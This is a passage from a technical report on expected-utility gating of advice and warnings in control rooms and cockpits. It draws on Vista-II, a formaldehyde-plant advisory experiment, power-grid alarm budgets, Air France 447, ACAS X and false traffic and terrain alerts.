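Stopping ranks higher even though the engine is probably sound, so the advice is cautious without a separate gate.

Barry and colleagues surveyed all the flight controllers responsible for these burns to obtain the prior probabilities and the utilities. The utilities expressed the controllers' "gut feeling" about the right response to each fault. Vista-II held different sets of utilities for different situations, so the ranking could change with the stakes. The controller used menus to specify whether the burn was critical and what backup remained.

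Horvitz and Barry also made the utilities depend on time, because an engine with a propellant failure becomes more likely to explode the longer it burns:

expected utility of action *A* at time *t* = sum over all faults *H* of P(*H* | readings) × utility(*A*, *H*, *t*)

They asked an expert how the chances of ending the mission early or losing the Shuttle depended on the fault, the action and how long the fault had lasted. Barry and colleagues describe utilities that varied with the situation but do not mention time, so the version that entered service may have been simpler.

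Vista-II replaced a short summary with a full list of faults when a fault's probability reached a fixed threshold, which a controller could set. A sample screen shows the threshold at 0.50. At that setting, a harmless fault with a probability of 0.6 would bring up the list, but a catastrophic one with a probability of 0.4 would not. The first prototype had partly addressed this problem with a second list that ranked faults by their probability multiplied by the harm from delay.

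Another setting, which was 0.80 on the same screen, stopped the program from updating its probabilities and recommendations. Barry and colleagues wanted this because some faults are easy to recognise at first but later resemble a different fault. However, freezing the calculation is risky if the early evidence comes from a failing sensor, because a second sensor could then contradict that evidence without changing the advice.

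### The value of revealing and displaying information

Vista's designers also wanted to calculate which readings to put on the screen, because each one takes time to consider in an emergency. Horvitz and Barry defined the *expected value of revealed information* (EVRI) to measure how much a hidden item would improve an expert's choice of action:

EVRI = expected utility of the action chosen with the item − expected utility of the action chosen without it

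The expert chooses based on the displayed evidence, but the software uses all its evidence to evaluate the choices the expert would make with and without additional information. Suppose the operator of the invented tank sees only the low reading and puts the fault probability at 0.01. An automatic check has flagged the sensor, which raises *f* to 0.154, but the screen doesn't show the flag. The operator would therefore add nitrogen, which is worth 53.8 units. Seeing the flag would lead the operator to read the mechanical gauge first, which is worth 56.9, so revealing it is worth 3.1 units. If two independent checks have flagged the sensor, *f* is 0.766 and revealing both flags is worth about 174 units.

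An item that would not change the operator's action has an EVRI of zero. EVRI can also be negative. For example, if the screen shows a flag on a sensor but not the later inspection that cleared it, the operator may reject good advice.

The net version of the measure subtracts the utility lost during the time needed to read the item. If considering the single flag takes two minutes and each minute reduces utility by 2 units, revealing it lowers expected utility by 0.9 units, so the software should leave it off the screen. Two flags would still be well worth the delay.

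EVRI assumes that the operator reasons as well as the software's best model. The *expected value of displayed information* (EVDI) instead uses the probability that a particular kind of operator will take each action:

EVDI = average expected utility of the operator's actions with the item − average expected utility of the operator's actions without it

Each average weights the possible actions by how likely the operator is to take them, and allows for the time spent reading. Suppose that when *f* is 0.766 at the invented tank, 90% of operators add nitrogen if they haven't seen the two flags, and 40% do if they have. The others read the gauge. Adding nitrogen is worth −130 units and reading the gauge is worth 45, so the flags raise the average from −112.5 to −25. Ignoring delay, the flags' EVDI is 87.5 units, about half of what they would be worth to an ideal operator.

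The difficulty is estimating how operators will respond. Horvitz and Barry asked expert trainers to start with the full engine network, remove the distinctions that trainees tended to miss, and revise the probabilities. These models predicted what a trainee would believe after seeing a given display. To predict actions, they tried assuming either that trainees would choose the best action given their beliefs, or only that trainees would be more likely to choose actions that seemed better to them. They report validating the models of belief but still wanted studies of real users to confirm the predicted actions.

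Horvitz and Barry point out that the traditional main screen did not graph how readings had changed over time, although these trends can be strong evidence of a sensor failure. Software using the expected value of revealed information (EVRI) could have helped controllers notice faulty sensors by showing a graph when seeing it would change the best action.

The evidence that Vista worked is mostly technical. Its developers tested a prototype in the laboratory, put Vista-II through certification tests and reported enthusiastic reviews from controllers and trainees. When Horvitz and Barry wrote, only a prototype of the next version used EVRI to highlight important readings in colour. They considered EVRI better suited to live monitoring, where experts made the decisions, and EVDI more promising for training. None of these publications compares controllers' decisions with and without Vista, or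 reports how often its diagnoses were right during missions. They therefore show that engineers could run these calculations on live data, but not how much the calculations improved decisions.

### From a conflict to advice at a formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a more recent system for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their paper, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, includes an experiment on people. The plant's methanol tank closely resembles the invented tank, including the pump and the nitrogen supply.

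The software uses an *influence diagram*, which is a Bayesian network with decisions and utilities added. This one predicts the state of the tank minute by minute for the next ten minutes. In the first test scenario, the automatic pressure control fails and the nitrogen stops flowing while the pump keeps running. The software then produces its advice in five steps:

1. Automatic control normally supplies about 4 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. The control is on but the measured flow is low, a combination so unusual that the conflict measure becomes positive.
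2. The software looks for a fault that would explain the conflict. A failure of the control valve makes the measure negative, so the software accepts this explanation.
3. With that fault entered, the influence diagram compares the available settings. It predicts the pressure, estimates the probabilities of an explosion and an implosion, and weights them by their costs. (The designers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million.) The best option is to switch to manual control and set the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.
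4. A second program proposes an exact flow of 5.6. It learned to control the plant through reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results.
5. Because 5.6 lies within the recommended interval, the screen shows it along with the fault. If the learned controller had proposed 8, the screen would have shown only the interval.

The last step is a kind of gate, but it only checks whether the learned controller agrees with the influence diagram, and both rely on measurements from the same plant. If the pressure sensor read too low, both might recommend too much nitrogen, and the exact value would pass the check. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) calls the range a "confidence interval", but it comes from dividing the possible flows into bands and doesn't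 indicate how likely the advice is to be right.

The faults Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe are in the automatic controls and the nitrogen supply. A broken flow meter that read low would create the same conflict, and the software could attribute the conflict to the valve. A working pressure sensor might limit the damage, because the influence diagram also uses the pressure to choose the flow.

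The second scenario shows how the software handles an uncertain diagnosis. The main nitrogen source fails, but the software first attributes the low flow to the control valve because the two faults look alike. The conflict remains ten seconds later, so the software identifies the correct fault and recommends the backup supply. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the software also recommends reducing the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure until then. The software seems to treat each diagnosis as certain when it compares actions. Vista's method would have weighted each action by the probabilities of both faults.

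In the third scenario, a cooling control fails and the reactor may overheat. The software first recommends manual control. When that doesn't help, it tells the operator to call a supervisor, who sends someone to fix the equipment. Meanwhile, the operator uses further advice from the software to keep the reactor's temperature safe. Mietkiewicz and colleagues present the call as a response to the identified fault, not as the result of comparing the expected utilities of calling and waiting. The message to call also differs from a sensor warning because it concerns a problem that nobody can fix from the control room.

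### Speed and performance with the formaldehyde system

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested the system on 48 volunteers, mostly students, many of them studying for a master's degree in chemical engineering. All had procedures on a screen, and 25 also received the software's advice while 23 did not. The timing results come from 21 people in each group. The table gives average times in seconds, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large if the advice had no effect.

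| Scenario | Reaction time without advice | Reaction time with advice | *p* | Response time without advice | Response time with advice | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen source fails | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 | 361 | 155 | below 0.01 |
| Cooling control fails | 190 | 117 | 0.14 | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

The researchers also graded overall performance by how quickly each participant cleared the low-pressure alarm relative to the others. Participants with advice did better in the first scenario (*p* < 0.01) and probably in the second (*p* = 0.05), but the groups did not differ in the third (*p* = 1.00).

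The reaction times probably overstate the benefit. They measure how soon a participant switched to manual control, which the software told the advised group to do. The advice could also appear before the alarm. A fast reaction therefore shows that people followed the advice promptly, but it is only indirect evidence that they handled the fault well.

The response times in the third scenario are harder to interpret. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a later study on the same simulator, defines this measure as how long the operator kept the temperature from spiking, so a longer time is better. If the earlier study used the same definition, the advised group did slightly worse, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

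Abbas and colleagues, who seem to have analysed the same experiment, found almost no difference between the groups in whether the plant recovered or how serious the consequences were. They also observed that people with advice struggled to follow it when many alarms sounded at once. The advice seems to have saved time on the simpler faults without making the plant noticeably safer.

### Workload and situation awareness

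Participants rated six aspects of their workload. Those with advice reported less frustration (*p* = 0.02), but the other five aspects and the overall score did not differ clearly between the groups. Mietkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the advice reduced workload, citing the lower frustration and a lower average heart rate. The heart-rate evidence is weak because it came from only 31 people and one of the two tests gave *p* = 0.09.

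*Situation awareness* is a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. The researchers measured it during each scenario by asking participants about the plant's current state, what they expected to happen and how complex the situation was. Participants with advice scored clearly lower overall and on the monitoring and intervention parts, but not on planning. Participants also rated their own awareness in a questionnaire after each scenario, and these ratings did not differ significantly between people with and without advice.

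The questions asked during the scenarios are probably better evidence than the later self-ratings, because people may not realise they missed something. The drop is also plausible because Abbas and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that those with advice looked mainly at the suggestion box and the controls, and less at the written procedures.

In their results and discussion, Abbas and colleagues report that people with advice scored lower on both measures of situation awareness, but their abstract and conclusion state that the system increased it. They base the comparison on each person's average over the three scenarios and report no significance test for it. They also report 47 participants, although their group sizes add up to 48.

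Within the advised group, people who followed the suggested values more closely had higher awareness, which could explain the contradiction. But people who understood the plant well may simply have been better at carrying out the advice, so this finding doesn't show that receiving advice increased awareness. The comparison between the groups is better evidence of the system's effect, and it suggests that the system reduced awareness.

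Neither paper tested what happens when the advice is wrong. No scenario included a faulty sensor, and Abbas and colleagues treated the learned controller's suggestions as optimal, so the experiment cannot show whether lower awareness makes operators worse at rejecting bad advice.

Amazu and colleagues later compared four versions of the control room, analysing data from 87 of 92 participants. One change filtered out less important alarms without adding advice. It made little difference in the two simpler scenarios, but in the cooling scenario it reduced the proportion of participants who let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (*p* = 0.034). A clearer display can therefore help where the software's advice had shown no clear benefit.

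### Power-grid assistants that ask for attention

Power-grid software comes closer to weighing a warning against silence. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which programs ran a simulated grid and could raise an alarm when they lacked confidence in their own actions. Each alarm used one unit of the simulated operator's "attention budget". The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three, so a program could raise about three alarms every two days.

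Alarms had to arrive at a useful time. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed, and 35 minutes was ideal:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of notice| ÷ 25) × area factor

The area factor was 1 if the program identified the right part of the grid and 0.67 otherwise. An alarm that identified the right area 20 minutes before a failure therefore scored 40 points. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200, and avoiding failure scored 100. This alarm score made up 30% of the total, and operating costs determined the rest.

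A program that maximised its expected score would have to compare the expected results of raising an alarm and staying silent. Suppose the probability of a failure in 35 minutes is 2%, and an alarm would improve the score by 300 points if the failure occurred. The alarm would then add 6 points on average. A false alarm loses no points directly, but it uses attention that the program may need later. When the attention budget is full, the program cannot save any more, so it gives up little by raising an alarm. When only one unit is left, an alarm leaves the program unable to raise another for about 16 hours, so it should wait for stronger evidence. The best threshold for raising an alarm therefore changes with the number of recent alarms.

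The winning program used a simpler rule. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it first tried to relieve an overloaded line by reconfiguring the grid, then by adjusting generator output, and finally by disconnecting lines. If none of these worked, it raised an alarm.

The attention budget is a useful way to represent alarm fatigue, but it simplifies how people behave. Every alarm uses the same amount of attention, helpful or not, although Marot and colleagues expect relevant alarms to build trust and irrelevant ones to damage it. No real operator received the alarms. The programs also had complete information about the grid, so the uncertainty was about what to do, not whether a sensor was working.

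Real control rooms make limited use of AI decision support. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes such support for grid operators as "still in its infancy". The paper's example tool, GridOptions, leaves full control to people and still needs a way to measure the uncertainty of its recommendations.

For hydrogen leaks, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) suggests training operators to interpret uncertainty, or adding a warning layer that marks highly uncertain predictions as potentially unreliable. The operator should then act cautiously and trigger a safety barrier instead of waiting, while an independent emergency shutdown system remains in place. The warning depends on how uncertain the prediction is, not on how the operator's actions would differ with and without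 it.

### Calculated decisions and fixed rules

The systems calculate some of the decisions that a gate needs and leave the rest to fixed rules:

| System | What it calculates | What fixed rules determine |
|---|---|---|
| Vista-II | Probabilities of engine and sensor faults; expected utilities of four actions | When to show the full list of faults; when to stop updating the advice |
| Formaldehyde system | Whether readings conflict; expected utilities of control settings | Advising action only if the conflict is above zero; showing an exact value only inside the interval; calling a supervisor |
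| Winning grid program | Simulated effects of possible actions | When to raise an alarm |

None of these systems uses expected utility to choose between advice, silence and a warning. For example, when the formaldehyde software finds no conflict, it recommends monitoring the plant, regardless of how much harm an undetected fault could do.

EVDI could provide the missing comparison. Horvitz and Barry note that the displayed information could include the software's own conclusions, so engineers could treat advice, silence and a warning as three possible displays. Suppose that operators at the invented tank add nitrogen 90% of the time after advice, 60% after silence and 10% after a warning. Otherwise they read the gauge first. Ignoring any difference in delay, the expected utilities are:

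| Fault probability | Advise | Stay silent | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82.4 | 74.6 | 61.6 |
| 0.2 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 54.4 |

The system should show its advice at *f* = 0.05 and warn at *f* = 0.2. Silence is never best in this version, because it always ranks between the other two options.

The arithmetic is simple, but engineers would need to learn how operators respond to each message. Vista's trainers could at least estimate what trainees would believe after seeing different readings. The formaldehyde experiment compared people with and without advice, but none of them received a warning that a sensor might be faulty.

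## What happened when aircraft advised pilots from bad data?

Aircraft, like the control rooms, rely largely on fixed rules to remove doubtful advice and to bring it back. The clearest record of such rules comes from Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders 23 months later. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, used them to work out what the crew's displays had shown from second to second, and published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

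### What the ice did to the instruments

An aircraft calculates its airspeed using Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Flight 447, an A330, had three. It was cruising at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes. At 2:10:05 Universal Time the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The airspeed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

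The error spread, because the computers use the same pressure to calculate other quantities. The BEA gives the example of an A330 at 35,000 feet flying into a 30-knot headwind. If ice makes its speed read Mach 0.3 instead of Mach 0.8, the displayed airspeed drops from 272 knots to 97 and the altitude reads about 300 feet low. The calculated wind changes too, since it is the difference between the speed over the ground, which the ice doesn't affect, and the speed through the air. The ground speed is still 431 knots, but the calculated speed through the air is now 182:

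431 − 182 = 249 knots of tailwind

A 30-knot headwind cannot become a 249-knot tailwind within seconds. The jump is a large residual, and it points to a blocked probe.

The flight-control computers had their own check for blocked probes, which looked for a fall in airspeed of more than 30 knots in one second. It detected the blockage, and the computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. But the crew received no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. The central display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and new messages quickly displaced earlier ones.

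A gate would therefore have had good evidence of a sensor fault almost immediately, but the aircraft had no option to warn the pilots about the fault. The BEA recommended that EASA, the European aviation regulator, study a dedicated warning for such cases.

It is unclear how much such a warning would have helped. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds", so the crew already knew part of what the warning would have contained. But neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which crews in seventeen similar incidents also rarely used. A message naming the procedure might have made it easier to connect the lost speeds with it.

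### Steering advice that returned by itself

The *flight director* is a pair of green bars on each pilot's main display that show how to steer. The horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose. This is advice, because the pilot still moves the controls.

The flight director needs at least two valid sets of air data and two valid sets of motion data. Without them, its bars disappear, but it stays switched on. The bars return by themselves once the data have been valid again for about a second, whereas the autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot presses a button.

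On flight 447 the bars came and went several times:

| Time | What the bars advised | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05–2:10:17 | Bars disappear at 2:10:08 | Sounds briefly, twice |
| 2:10:17–2:10:21 | Return to cruising altitude | Silent |
| 2:10:26–2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute | Silent |
| 2:10:42–2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Silent |
| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Continuous from 2:10:51 |
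| 2:11:40–2:12:52 | No bars | Stops at about 2:11:45, restarts later |
| 2:12:52–2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | On and off |

The most important change came at 2:10:26. Until then the bars had targeted the cruising altitude, but they returned with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute. The aircraft was already climbing at about that rate because the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, so the bars were now recommending an accidental climb. The new target appeared only as a small label at the top of the display, and neither pilot called it out.

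This advice was also based on wrong data. The left-hand airspeed did not recover until about 2:10:36, and the standby airspeed took half a minute longer. With two of the three speeds wrong, any pair the software accepted as valid must have included at least one bad reading.

Like two clogged flow meters, iced probes can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the invented tank had two pressure sensors on the same pipe, and after a disturbance there was a 30% chance that dirt had clogged both. Sound sensors agree 99% of the time and clogged ones half the time. If the two readings agree, the fault probability is:

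*f* = (0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.178

This is still above the tank's threshold of 0.143, so the gate should keep warning. If clogged sensors agreed only 10% of the time, *f* would fall to 0.041 and the gate could allow advice again.

The longest display began at 2:10:47, after the left and right probes had cleared and both speeds were correct. The advice was still bad, because it called for a further climb from an aircraft that was running out of speed. A gate that checked only for sensor faults might well have allowed it. The gate would also have needed an estimate of how often the flight director gives bad advice from good data just after an upset, when its target may be left over from the upset.

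A sensor can also mislead as it recovers. When the right-hand probe cleared, its airspeed reading jumped. An arrow on the display predicts the airspeed ten seconds ahead from recent changes, so for several seconds it probably indicated that the aircraft was accelerating. The BEA considers this one of several reasons why the co-pilot may have feared flying too fast when the danger was flying too slowly.

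At 2:10:47 a gate could have shown the flight director bars, left them off with no message, or left them off with a message that the airspeeds had just been unreliable. The aircraft's computers had enough data to make showing the bars look like a poor choice. The speeds had disagreed for much of the previous 40 seconds, the standby speed was still wrong, and the aircraft was some 2,000 feet above its assigned altitude and about 50 knots slower than before.

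It is uncertain whether the co-pilot followed the bars, but the BEA thinks they probably influenced him. The aircraft symbol on his display stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it, while the stall warning sounded. The BEA also points out that the bars became more credible because they disappeared and returned, since pilots could reasonably infer that any bars on display were valid. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight director, but the crew had to remember that procedure under great stress.

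The BEA recommended that EASA review when the flight director bars should reappear and when a pilot should have to act before they do. It also recommended that the bars either disappear during a stall warning or show commands suited to a stall.

### A warning that stopped during the stall

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the *angle of attack*, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. On the A330, a synthetic voice calls "stall, stall" when the angle of attack exceeds a limit. But if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the software treats the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stops. This rule prevents false warnings when there is too little airflow for the sensors to measure the angle properly.

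The rule interfered with the warning twice on flight 447. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot's movements should have set off the warning for several seconds, but it sounded only briefly because ice had caused some of the measured speeds to drop below 60 knots. The BEA suggests that such short bursts could have seemed spurious.

The second time, the stall caused the low speeds. The stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds when the captain returned to the cockpit and, according to FlightGlobal, stopped just as he came in. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but each time the co-pilot then lowered it enough for the measurements to become valid, the warning restarted. On at least two occasions he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up again, which silenced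 the warning.

This error differs from the return of the steering bars, which restored advice on a doubtful basis. Here the stall warning stopped, which a crew could take as a sign of safety, but losing the speed data was evidence of a stall. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the probability of a stall was 0.99 before the speeds became invalid, and that such low readings are 50 times as likely in a deep stall as in other flight. The odds of a stall then rise from 99 to 1 to 4,950 to 1, a probability of 0.9998.

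At that moment, a gate could have continued the warning from the last valid reading, stopped it, or replaced it with a message that stall detection had lost its data during a stall. It could also have used the altitude and rate of descent as evidence. At 35,000 feet, an airspeed reading below 60 knots means either that the measurement has failed or that the aircraft is no longer flying normally, and the crew needs to know in either case. The BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low measured speeds and when it should also have a visual signal.

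A better rule might not have saved the aircraft. The BEA considers it was doubtless too late to recover control by the time the captain returned, and neither co-pilot had mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds when it worked as intended.

### What changed after the accident

EASA updated its technical standards for Pitot probes and committed to addressing the BEA's recommendations. In December 2010 it had already told A330 crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeeds had been consistent for 30 seconds, because the autopilot might otherwise pitch the aircraft abruptly. American regulators later concluded that A330s and A340s needed new software to stop crews from reconnecting the autopilot while airspeeds were unreliable.

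The 30-second wait is a simple way to allow for sensors that agree by coincidence, but it would not have been enough for the steering bars on flight 447. The left and right speeds were both correct from 2:10:46 at the latest, so bars that followed the same rule could have returned at about 2:11:16, when the stall warning had already been sounding for 25 seconds. The recommendation to link the bars to the stall warning is therefore needed as well.

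### How ACAS X decides whether to alert

Collision avoidance is the part of aviation closest to expected-utility gating. Large airliners worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which locates nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. It can issue a *traffic advisory*, which alerts pilots to another aircraft, or a *resolution advisory*, which recommends a manoeuvre such as a climb.

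Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) write in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has greatly reduced the risk of midair collisions, but that its logic is hard to modify and does not easily accept new kinds of tracking data. Its fixed rules also work poorly when pilots respond unexpectedly, as in the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany.

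Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, name noisy sensors and variable pilot behaviour among the main difficulties for any such system. Its planned successor, ACAS X, deals with both by treating them as probabilities:

1. Tracking software estimates where the other aircraft is and how it is moving. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, a summary of the project, describes the result as a probability distribution over relative positions and velocities instead of a single best guess.
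2. Engineers assign a very high cost to a collision and a small one to an alert, so that the system avoids needless alerts without tolerating much risk.
3. *Dynamic programming* finds the best action for every situation by working backward from the moment when the aircraft are closest. For each action it adds the immediate cost to the average cost of what may follow, assuming the best choices from then on. The engineers do this in advance and store the results in a table.
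4. In flight, the software looks up the cost of each action in each possible situation, weights the costs by the current probabilities, and selects the action with the lowest average.

The third step lets the system weigh an alert now against an alert later. In a made-up case, a collision costs 100 units and an alert costs 1. Another aircraft has a 2% chance of a collision if nobody manoeuvres. An alert now would cut that to 0.1%, for an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. In five seconds, however, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft will clearly be passing at a safe distance. In the remaining 10% of cases the chance of a collision will be 20%, which a late alert can cut to 2%. Waiting therefore costs:

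0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.02 × 100) = 0.3

The system should wait. But if a late alert could only reduce the chance of a collision to 15%, the expected loss from waiting would be 1.6, and the system should alert immediately. This is another value-of-information calculation, in which the check is the next few seconds of tracking.

The fourth step can produce an alert even when the most likely position is safe, just as Vista's ranking could favour stopping an engine that was probably sound.

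In simulations based on recorded radar data, ACAS X significantly improved on TCAS in both safety and everyday operation. With a fixed cut-off, designers usually have to accept more alerts to reduce risk. ACAS X is designed to reduce both alerts and risk by alerting later when waiting is safe and earlier when it isn't. These results depend on how closely the simulated pilots and sensors resemble real ones.

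They also depend on the kinds of error included. Sensor noise means that a real aircraft is not exactly at its measured position, and a probability distribution over positions represents this well. But a false signal can make the system track an aircraft that doesn't exist. The distribution then describes where that false target might be, and less noise only makes the target look more definite. The system needs a separate probability that the target is false, much as the Bayesian networks for sensors need a variable for the sensor's status. The ACAS X actions are also limited to manoeuvres and silence, with no warning that the tracking data are doubtful.

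### False collision alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, several aircraft approaching Reagan National Airport near Washington received alerts about traffic that was not there. The alerts came a month after a collision near the same airport killed 67 people. A Republic Airways crew at about 1,200 feet reported that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*, and a PSA Airlines crew reported two traffic advisories. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said there was no conflicting traffic. Senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing that some of the alerts recommended evasive action (Fortune, 2025).

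Cruz blamed tests of counter-drone equipment by the US Navy and the Secret Service. According to FlightGlobal, he said the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS despite FAA warnings to both agencies, and the acting head of the FAA confirmed this account. The Secret Service denied involvement, and an investigation was still open the following month, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA had found the Secret Service operating its system outside the agreed requirements. The radio interference is well established, but the agencies disagreed about who was responsible.

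Pilots are trained to follow a resolution advisory promptly unless they judge it unsafe, and this makes sense even when false alerts are common. Suppose that missing a genuine alert is 200 times as harmful as following a false one. The threshold formula then gives:

200 ÷ (200 + 1) = 0.995

The system should show the alert unless it is at least 99.5% likely to be false. In the invented tank example, the gate withheld advice at a fault probability of one in seven, because following bad advice was the greater danger there. A false alert can also be dangerous near an airport, where a sudden climb at 1,200 feet may take the aircraft towards real traffic. If a missed alert were only ten times as harmful as a false one, the threshold would fall to 90.9%.

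A gate in one of these cockpits could have shown the alert, suppressed it, or shown it with a caution that the target might be false. The evidence needed to choose among these options was scattered. Each aircraft had its own radio measurements and what its pilots could see. Controllers had radar, and only someone who compared several crews' reports could have noticed that phantom traffic kept appearing in the same area. After the first few reports, controllers could have warned later arrivals about false alerts, but a warning strong enough to make pilots ignore TCAS would have been risky so soon after a real collision.

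Preventing the interference is safer because pilots then don't have to judge an alert within seconds. The FAA took this approach to a different hazard in February 2026, when it briefly closed El Paso airport to all traffic over safety concerns about tests of a counter-drone laser at a nearby army base, according to sources cited in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026).

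### False terrain warnings from spoofed positions

Terrain-warning systems are vulnerable to false signals too. They compare the aircraft's position, usually from satellite navigation, with a stored map of the ground, and sound a "pull up" warning if the terrain ahead is too close. *Spoofing*, the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals, can shift the calculated position to a place where the map shows a mountain, and crews have received such warnings at cruising altitude. The receiver may keep giving a wrong position after the aircraft has left the area where the signals were being spoofed.

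Pilots usually respond to a "pull up" warning by climbing immediately, because a genuine warning leaves little time to check. In many aircraft, the crew can switch off the map-based warnings and keep more basic ones, which use a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly. Switching off the map-based warnings prevents false alarms, but also removes protection the crew may need when descending towards an airport among mountains.

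A gate could show the warning, suppress it, or replace it with a message that the satellite position is doubtful, and the best choice depends on where the aircraft is. At 38,000 feet, higher than any mountain, the ordinary altimeter reading is enough to show that a terrain warning is almost certainly false. During a night approach in the mountains, the fault probability for the same receiver with the same history of spoofing might be 0.5. The gate should leave the warning on in that case, because a needless climb is far less harmful than hitting the ground. If the gate suppresses the map-based warnings, the display should make this obvious, or the crew may take silence to mean the way ahead is clear, as with the stall warning on flight 447.

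Motion sensors can be used to check satellite positions because radio signals don't affect them. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles in a minute. If its satellite position moves 60 miles in that minute, the residual is at least 52 miles and the satellite position is almost certainly wrong. If an attacker shifts the position gradually, the residual is much smaller and as hard to detect as slow drift in a pressure sensor.

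## How do people respond to wrong, uncertain or missing advice?

To fill in a utility table, engineers need to know how people usually react to bad advice, but an accident shows only how one crew reacted. The surest way to find out is to give many people wrong advice on purpose. The formaldehyde experiment did not do this, but researchers have done it with pilots in simulators and nurses reading patient records.

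### Wrong advice about ice

Ice can make either an aircraft's wing or its tailplane stall. The two stalls are easy to confuse, which is dangerous because pilots generally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by raising it. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice, although pilots cannot always see the tail.

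Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested a decision aid for in-flight icing on 27 commercial pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

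According to Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, the stall rate was 30% without the aid, 18% when the aid was right and 89% when it was wrong. Those three figures are enough to calculate a threshold for choosing between this aid's information and none. If only stalls matter, withholding accurate information raises the stall rate by 11.9 percentage points, and showing inaccurate information raises it by 58.9:

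threshold = 11.9 ÷ (11.9 + 58.9) = 0.168

The aid would therefore have to be right at least 83% of the time to prevent more stalls than it caused. At 70%, the overall stall rate would be:

0.7 × 18.1% + 0.3 × 88.9% = 39.3%

This is worse than having no aid. The calculation is rough, because it uses data from a few pilots and assumes that the published rates apply to every approach. It also treats silence as equivalent to having no aid, which probably underestimates the risk of silence. The pilots without an aid knew they had to look for ice themselves, but pilots whose aid normally reports ice might take silence to mean there is none. If silence led to stalls 40% of the time, the threshold would rise to 0.31.

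### Showing the data without the command

Sarter and Schroeder found that status and command displays both helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, and that wrong information was especially harmful on the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. They suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work, such as process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

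Bragg and colleagues interpret the same experiment slightly differently. They think a command display may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if some of its commands are wrong. They favour a status display when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would be very harmful. This fits the expected-utility rule, in which urgency can raise the threshold for withholding advice and severe harm lowers it.

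The status display showed the aid's own diagnosis rather than raw data, and when that diagnosis was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. The result therefore does not show that a system with a doubtful sensor should display the data and withhold the command. In the invented tank example, a system that hides "add nitrogen" but leaves "pressure low" on the screen gives no advice, and the operator may still act on the false reading.

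A useful middle option would have to identify the doubtful data. Suppose the invented tank's screen keeps the low reading, marks it as suspect and shows the pump and nitrogen flows beside it, leaving the operator to judge. If this is worth 80 units with a healthy sensor and −10 with a faulty one, its expected utility is 80 − 90*f*. It would be the best option when *f* is between 0.095 and 0.286. Advice would be better below that range, and a full warning would be better above it.

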